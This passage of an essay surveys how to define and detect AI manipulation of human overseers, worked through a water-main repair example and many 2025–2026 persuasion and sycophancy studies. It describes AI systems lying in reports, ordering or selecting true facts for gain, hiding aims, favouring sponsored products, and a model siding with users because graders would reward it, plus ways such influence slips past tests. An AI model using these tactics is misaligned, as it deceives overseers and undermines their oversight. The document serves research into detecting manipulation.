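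"Distorting" suggests that there is some undistorted behaviour to compare with, and the clause about a decision people "would not otherwise have made" explicitly requires a baseline. A system can meet the definition through its objective alone, without having the effect, but on a natural reading it must then be aiming at a decision the person would not otherwise have made. In the case of the false survey, almost any honest alternative can serve as the baseline, because the overseer would have chosen replacement. In the case of the order of the facts, at least 30% of overseers would have chosen differently after reading the other page, but neither page is what would "otherwise" have happened.

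European consumer law already had a similar phrase in the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive's usual reference point is an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, so a court can apply a legal standard without reconstructing what a particular customer wanted. But an average consumer may still have no settled preference between two unfamiliar options.

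The article's other conditions exclude many of the doubtful cases. An overseer who has all the facts can make an informed decision whichever plan is presented first, and choosing the less suitable of two sound plans would seldom cause significant harm, though a false survey could lead to a burst main. The table applies the definitions to the three versions of the water main story. Its last column assumes that the assistant chose the order to get short jobs.

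| Definition of manipulation | True report of a missing part | False survey result | Order of true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, if the overseer can't easily discover the aim |
| Inducing faulty beliefs, emotions or attention | No | Yes | Only if the road gets more attention than it deserves |
| Carelessness about reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | No, if the assistant reports openly | Yes | Yes |
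| Change the person can't direct | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Probably not |

The definitions give the same answer in cases where people already agree about what counts as manipulation. They differ on whether the order in which an assistant presents facts can be manipulative, and those that give a firm answer base it on the assistant's aim or on what it failed to consider.

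### Explaining and manipulating by the same acts

In a later post, Armstrong doubts that any definition can fully separate manipulation from explanation. Someone who explains a complicated matter leaves out some details, simplifies others, stresses what will help the listener and chooses an order. A clever manipulator does the same things. Truthfulness doesn't separate them either, since a news feed that shows someone every real plane crash can badly mislead them about how dangerous flying is. Armstrong concludes that the only difference is whether the listener understands the situation better at the end. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it has a reason to aim for particular states of mind, which a ban on manipulation was supposed to prevent.

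A commenter on the post shows that even better understanding may not be enough. In the commenter's example, someone who must choose between two options overestimates both, then sees a large amount of accurate data about Option 2 and none about Option 1.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the data | 1 | 2 | Option 2 |
| Estimate after the data | 1 | 2/3 | Option 1 |
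| True value | 1/2 | 2/3 | Option 2 |

The person started with the right choice for the wrong reasons and now makes the wrong one, which costs them 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. It doesn't take much data. Suppose the person gives their initial estimate as much weight as one observed result. After n results that average 2/3, their estimate of Option 2 is

(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1)

After three results this equals 1, the same as the estimate for Option 1, and a fourth result reverses the choice.

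By most measures the person understands more than before. Their error about Option 2 has fallen from 4/3 to 0, and their estimate of the gap between the options has improved. Option 2 is actually ahead by 1/6. They used to think it was ahead by 1, an error of 5/6. They now think it is behind by 1/3, which is a smaller error of 1/2 but ranks the options in the wrong order.

The person would even have asked for the data. In the commenter's version, their uncertainty about Option 2's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves a 16% chance that it is worth less than 1. Learning the true value would let them avoid some bad choices, so they would expect to gain about 0.08. But a speaker who already knows both values can predict that this particular data will mislead them. The commenter would count sharing the data for that reason as manipulation.

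Data on both options would have led the person back to Option 2. Experience would have too, if they could choose repeatedly. After three tries of Option 1 that averaged 1/2, their estimate of it would fall below 2/3 by the same method. But a water company replaces a main only once, so it can't correct its choice this way. An assistant that truthfully reported every delay in past replacements, but nothing about past repairs, could mislead an overseer who was too optimistic about both.

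A definition could require that the listener understand whatever decides the choice. That works in the example because the options have true values. But if each plan's worth depends on a trade-off the overseer hasn't made, there is no true value to show whether the selected facts led them to the worse choice.

Another commenter thinks Armstrong exaggerates the difficulty of measuring understanding, since teachers manage it well enough. Armstrong replies that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Education tends to change people's values along with their knowledge, for example by weakening their respect for tradition. He likes most of these changes but sees why people with other values object. Testing what a pupil knows about evolution doesn't settle whether the school should also have changed the pupil's values.

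### A mistaken picture of free will

Byrnes traces the problem to how people imagine free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and see Ahmed as his instrument. If nobody lied, we stop at Ahmed's will, as though nothing had caused it. But everyone's wants have causes, such as hunger, upbringing and other people's remarks. Byrnes argues that the better we can predict the effects of these causes, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really the person's own. An assistant that knows the figures of 70% and 40% can predict how often each page will lead to a replacement, and both pages affect the overseer's will.

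He also thinks that people choose the word to suit their feelings, calling an influence counsel or inspiration when they like it and manipulation when they don't. Books that teach readers to affect what others want have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI with a rule against manipulation could similarly classify whatever it wished to do as helpful counsel.

A definition doesn't have to use the everyday picture, even if Byrnes is right about it. A commenter describes deception without mentioning free will, as one party telling another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably cause false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes replied that a single example may not need free will, although the wider concept is closely tied to it. The commenter's description fits the false survey but not a full and truthful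 page, which may leave the overseer with no false beliefs.

The failure of many definitions doesn't prove that there is no good one. The person who devised the two-option example made this point to Armstrong, and a commenter on Byrnes's post gives a reason to expect that one exists. The commenter argues that a general intelligence probably solves hard problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The process working on each part must then leave the goals of the others alone, or the whole system would stop working. If so, capable minds may already contain some natural form of non-manipulation, though the commenter admits that the argument doesn't show how to define it. Byrnes doubts that human minds work this way. He thinks someone drying a sweater to wear that evening avoids shrinking it on the hottest setting because the wish to look nice stays at the back of their mind throughout.

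### Working without a sharp boundary

A concept can be useful without a precise boundary. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that no set of conditions is necessary and sufficient for manipulation. In his view, cases resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, depending on features such as secrecy, unwanted effects and the use of psychological weaknesses. The lie about corrosion would be near one end of this range and the report about the missing part near the other. Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, though he sees no line between them.

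Consent might help to identify clear cases, since someone who hires a life coach has agreed to be influenced. But a participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post points out that quite a few clients later feel their coach or therapist manipulated them. Another participant would let the people affected decide what counts as manipulation. They could tell an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases to them.

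A critic of this idea imagines an AI that wants a world full of pink ponies. It could learn which methods its user wouldn't object to and use them to lead the user to a future they would now reject. The user might never ask the question that would expose the plan. This is a serious difficulty for any definition that relies on people's verdicts, because a judgment that something was manipulative is itself elicited, and the user would form it partly from the AI's reports.

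Rules against specific practices depend less on such judgments. In 2025, Sunstein proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and he argues that an approximate definition is enough. A developer could forbid an assistant to misreport a survey, invent an expert, misstate the overseer's earlier decision or keep reopening a settled question. Armstrong suggests that such bans might make serious manipulation very unlikely if the AI also has limited abilities and values close to our own. But a system trained to win approval may find a method that nobody thought to ban.

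A commenter on Armstrong's post therefore suggested defining what is allowed instead. Computer security specialists do something similar when they let only approved programs run, which is usually safer than blocking known harmful ones. Explanation may also be easier to define than manipulation. Armstrong agreed that explanation can be defined, but he was not confident that anyone could define explanation free of manipulation.

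The water company could limit the assistant to filling in a fixed table with each plan's cost, length of road closure and expected life, and answering questions about the entries. This would leave the assistant little room to steer the overseer. But someone at the company would still have chosen to include the length of the closure and leave out the care home on that road.

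## Tests that could tell tampering from informing

A definition of manipulation helps a developer only if someone can check whether a case meets it. Suppose the overseer of the water main has read the assistant's page and chosen repair. The water company could question the overseer again under different conditions, or examine what the assistant writes and how that changes with the assistant's incentives. Every such test relies on some reference and gets some cases wrong.

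### Asking without the AI

The simplest test is to take the assistant away and ask the overseer again a week later. This compares the overseer's choice with their own later judgment, so it can expose a choice that depended on pressure or haste. It misses the lie about corrosion, because the overseer still believes it. It can also wrongly flag informing as tampering. An overseer who chose replacement because the assistant told them the supplier no longer makes a part may forget about the part and go back to repair.

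The company can instead compare different people, giving the assistant to a random half of a group of overseers and an engineer's report to the other half. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each half that approve the repair, the number of people needed in each half is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

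| Shift in approval | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 |

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether chatbots can steer people towards sponsored e-books. They aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about ten points. Few companies have 800 overseers. With 20 in each group, the assistant would have to raise approval from 50% to roughly 88% before the company had a good chance of noticing. Influencing only a gullible 2% of people moves the average by two points at most, so it belongs in the top row of the table.

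Collecting more judgments from the same few people doesn't solve this. Suppose ten overseers use the assistant and ten do not, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation ρ of 0.05. Then m judgments from one person give only as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) judgments from different people. This never exceeds 1/ρ, or 20, so ten overseers can't provide more information than 200 people judging once each. That is enough to detect a shift of about 14 points. The company could do better by switching the assistant on and off at random for each decision and comparing each overseer's decisions with and without it. But if the assistant has changed an overseer's standards, the overseer will also apply the new standards to decisions made without it, and the difference will shrink or vanish.

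A large difference is easy to detect but may be harmless. In the earlier example, the true report about the missing part raised support for replacement from 30% to 90%. By the same formula, detecting that effect would take about seven people per group.

### Other wordings and other advisers

One test is to ask the same question in several frames and use agreement between the answers as the reference, much as the unambiguous choice relation does. This reveals when a choice depended on which fact came first, but not when it depended on the lie about corrosion. A false alarm is likely when the two plans are nearly tied, since people often change their answers to close choices anyway.

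A user can also test an AI by rewording the request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models whose instructions favoured sponsored products. When users asked for a comparison, the average rate of sponsored recommendations from the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1%. The rate for the two OpenAI models, both several years old, fell from 53% to zero in 200 trials. A recommendation that disappears when someone asks for a comparison probably wasn't based on the product's merits. An AI that favoured the same product in both its table and its advice would pass this test.

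Another possibility is to have several advisers inform the overseer, some assigned to argue opposing positions. The reference is then the judgment of someone who has heard both sides. Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, do this with human experts. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, question experts who disagree, and answer the questionnaire again. In the water main example, an adviser with a reason to argue for replacement would probably check the survey and expose the lie.

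Opposed advisers can do harm when one side is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The first of three experiments used a version without safeguards, which raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. If the same person heard both sides, the effects might roughly cancel out, leaving the person unsure about something the evidence settles.

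Advisers may also not be independent of each other or of the person they advise. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six language models for help with 220 contested questions and told them which way the user leaned. On public policy, three of the six mostly argued for whatever the user already favoured. If an overseer tells such a model "I'm leaning towards repair" and asks for a second opinion, it will probably argue for repair.

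### Telling the overseer how they were influenced

The company could also explain to the overseer exactly how the assistant tried to influence them, then ask whether they still agree with their judgment. The baseline is then the judgment the overseer makes knowing about the influence, so the company doesn't need to find out what they thought before it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tried this on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. A control group got no notice, a second group saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included an order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the instructions added. The label gave people little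 new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* likewise found, with 955 people, that an AI was about as persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert.

The 6.3 points that survived may understate how much of the effect was informing, because the chatbot was supposed to persuade with facts and evidence, and people who learn that a speaker has an agenda may discount its true claims along with the misleading ones. An overseer might distrust an accurate report about the missing part for the same reason. The discount isn't inevitable. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, conversations with GPT-4 still weakened conspiracy beliefs when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds. The results may differ because conspiracy theories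 can be checked against evidence in a way that support for a policy can't, or because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the order to conceal.

In other experiments, disclosing the influence did not reduce it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote short essays, some with an AI that suggested phrases favouring one side. In the first study, the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they also moved the opinions of the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of them. In the second, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier. They warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but opinions shifted as far as they did without disclosure. A judgment can therefore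 survive disclosure because the person can't undo the influence, even if they would like to.

Salvi and colleagues' debriefing looks like stronger evidence that people stand by their choices, but it only tested whether they preferred their book to a dollar. Each participant picked a book and then decided whether to keep it or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had promoted and offered the same decision again. In the groups where the chatbot had actively persuaded people, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book therefore gave it up. Someone may prefer the promoted novel to a dollar and still wish they had chosen a different novel.

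Asking people whether an influence bothers them doesn't measure whether it changed their minds. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot in virtual reality. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with these signals and 12 of 46 without. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers disclosed the sensing. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as far as before. The conversations after disclosure always came last, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. The sample was also small.

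Even a person's considered reactions can conflict. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI help made people's political writing seem more opinionated than the writers were. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about them. A developer who asked whether a writer objected would reach the opposite conclusion from one who asked which version the same writer wanted.

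Debriefing changes people's minds most when it includes a correction. Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and another AI then rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is an improvement when the question is factual. But if a debriefing about road closures moved an overseer beyond their original view in the same way, the company would have one answer from before the persuasion, one from after it and one from after the debriefing, with no facts to choose between them.

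### Testing what the overseer understood

A quiz can be scored against the facts. The company could ask how long each plan would close the road, what the survey found, and whether the supplier still makes the part. An overseer who has read the false survey result will give the wrong answer about corrosion, and the company can correct the mistake before anyone digs up the road.

A perfect score doesn't show that the overseer saw a fair selection of facts. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. An automated fact-checker rated its arguments for conspiracy theories 90 out of 100 on average, almost the same as its arguments against them. The accurate arguments still raised belief by 4.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model. Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory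 at all. A participant who remembered every true claim would have passed a quiz on the conversation but still been misled.

The quiz can also fail people who have judged well. For example, an overseer who would reject any six-week closure because there is a care home on the road doesn't need to remember whether the new pipe lasts forty or fifty years.

### Changing what the assistant would gain

An assistant that informs people should write the same page whichever plan benefits it. The company can test this by changing the assistant's reward and comparing the pages. The baseline is then the same assistant with a different incentive, so nobody has to decide which page is neutral. This test applies Armstrong's idea of varying an AI's initial values.

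Salvi and colleagues randomly marked a fifth of the books in their experiment as sponsored, so people's tastes couldn't explain why they would favour those books. Without any influence, people should have chosen sponsored books about 20% of the time. The table shows the results.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
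| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured the influence without knowing which book anyone would otherwise have wanted. Fact-checking alone would have found little, because made-up claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books. The chatbots more often attached warnings to unsponsored books or described them flatly.

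The water company could toss a coin to decide which plan earns the assistant more, then compare

P(repair | repair pays more) − P(repair | replacement pays more)

The coin is unrelated to the state of the pipe or the overseer's values, so a difference means the assistant's incentive affected the decision. With human overseers, this comparison needs as many people as any other. But the company can have the assistant write hundreds of pages without showing them to anybody. If 70% of pages begin with the road when the incentive favors repair and 30% do when it favors replacement, the formula above gives a sample size of about 21 pages for each incentive.

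The comparison has to cover questions as well as statements. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the feature on which a sponsored product excels. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best matches those answers. In simulations, a mild instruction to favour a product had no effect, while an explicit instruction to steer through questions did. Similarly, an assistant that asked the overseer only how long the road could close might get an honest "two weeks" and recommend repair without making any claims.

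The gain can also go to someone else, as in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), which examines business recommendations that affect an executive's pay. In one trial, a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, lift income above a target and earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Models sometimes openly cite such a bonus as a business reason, so a search for concealment would miss its influence. Changing who benefits helps distinguish a response to the bonus from ordinary caution about spending.

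Pradhan and colleagues varied the user's opinion instead of the AI's reward. They first forced each model to pick a side on every question, then asked for advice on behalf of a user who leaned each way. Two other models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. If s₁ is the score when the user agrees with the model and s₂ the score when the user disagrees, then

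pull of the model's own view = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

pull of the user's view = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

Suppose an assistant picks repair, and scores +3 when the overseer leans towards repair and +1 when the overseer leans towards replacement. The assistant's own view has a pull of 2 and the overseer's a pull of 1. When the researchers asked on behalf of a hypothetical user, the models gave one-sided criticism in 46% of replies when the user disagreed with them and 16% when the user agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't say it held a view of its own.

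An honest engineer who thinks a plan is bad will also criticise its supporters more than people who don't support it, so the gap between 46% and 16% isn't in itself a sign of tampering. The failure to disclose a view is easier to object to. Disclosure rates varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 5 disclosing a view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%.

An assistant with a fixed habit can pass the incentive test. If training has taught it always to begin with the road, changing its reward on the day of the test may make no difference. The test can also raise false alarms, because an incentive carries information. An assistant that learns of a bonus for repairs might conclude that the company's engineers think repair is better, and recommend it in good faith. Højmark and colleagues found that when they taught a model what one authority preferred, it sometimes inferred that other authorities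 wanted the same, so they gave the grader and the other authority opposite preferences. They taught these preferences through training documents because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may recognise a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

### What laboratories and academic groups measure

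Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Measuring such a change requires a baseline, and the baseline in the company's main study was unusual.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. About a third read information cards, and the others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In half of those conversations, the model was also told to use manipulative techniques. Because the cards were one-sided too, finding no difference between the model and the cards means that they were about equally persuasive, not that the model had no influence. In the health experiments, people who talked to the model when it had no instructions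 to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards.

Those experiments also show what happens when nobody has an earlier preference. Participants chose between two invented food supplements. For example, one brought sleep quickly but risked morning grogginess, while the other worked slowly with less risk. Participants rated both after a short description, talked or read, and then rated them again. A move across the middle of the scale counted as a flipped belief, but the first rating was a reaction that participants had formed minutes earlier.

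The researchers separately counted eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. These appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and 8.8% when it was given only a goal. People's opinions usually changed about as much in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, and casting doubt on people's surroundings with larger ones. A count of techniques is a poor guide to how much an AI changes people's opinions, though it may be a fair measure of how the AI treats them.

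Some evaluations test what a model is willing to try, without human participants. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. *CogManip* (2026) tests for 15 manipulative strategies, including false authority and concealing facts, over several turns of conversation. These tests need no preference baseline, but somebody has to choose which topics or strategies to include. A model's refusal to persuade on request is also weak evidence about the habits it picks up from training on approval.

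Asking people whether they noticed any influence is less useful. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 people. In one comparison, 13.2% of those who talked to a manipulative agent reported signs of influence, compared with 28.9% of those whose agent could also use a set of manipulation strategies.

### What can be detected without a preference baseline

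False statements are the easiest to detect, because they can be checked against the actual state of the pipe. This is possible even for a large volume of text, since Costello and colleagues checked 95,705 claims automatically. Judgments that reverse after a trivial change of wording can also be detected, and the reversal shows that the answer shouldn't count as a firm preference, whatever caused it. A message selected for its effect on the grade can be detected when the grade changes and the message changes with it.

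Researchers can check for concealment by examining the AI's instructions or its internal activity. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one model, Ministral, whose replies matched users' political views almost perfectly. The classifier identified the side the model itself would pick with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. But finding something hidden doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that the hidden thing could be the aim, the psychological mechanism or the fact that an AI wrote the text.

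The table applies the tests to the water main. Under "Order chosen for gain", the assistant chose the order to get short jobs. In the last column, it always presents the same true considerations, whatever it stands to gain.

| Test | False survey result | True report of a missing part | Order chosen for gain | Same true selection every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same overseer later | Missed | Passes, if remembered | May be caught | Missed |
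| Compare groups with and without the assistant | Caught | False alarm | Caught, if the groups are large | Shows a difference from the engineer's report |
| Ask in several frames | Missed | Passes | Caught | Missed |
| Add opposed advisers | Caught, if one checks | Passes | Probably caught | Caught only if one adds something |
| Disclose the influence | Caught | May raise a false alarm | May be caught | Nothing to disclose |
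| Test comprehension | Caught | Passes | Missed | Missed |
| Change the assistant's gain | Caught, if it lied for gain | Passes | Caught | Missed |

Suppose the assistant always reports the cost, the length of the closure and the life of the pipe, and never mentions the care home. The overseer has never thought about water mains before. Every statement is true, the overseer understands all of them, and their order doesn't affect the choice. The overseer picks replacement, and picks it again a month later. The assistant has no secret aim and would have written the same page whatever the reward.

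A group that read an engineer's report might choose differently, but the engineer also decided what to leave out. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the same difficulty in detecting paid influence. Detection requires a neutral baseline, but a model's ordinary biases also work by emphasis and omission.

Another adviser might mention the care home, and the overseer might switch to repair, which would show that the omission mattered. But another could then point out that a repaired pipe will need a second closure past the same care home in ten years, and the overseer might switch back. Both additions are true and relevant. The company could keep adding considerations until the overseer stopped changing their mind, but the answer might then depend on which consideration came up last, or on when the advisers ran out of things to say.
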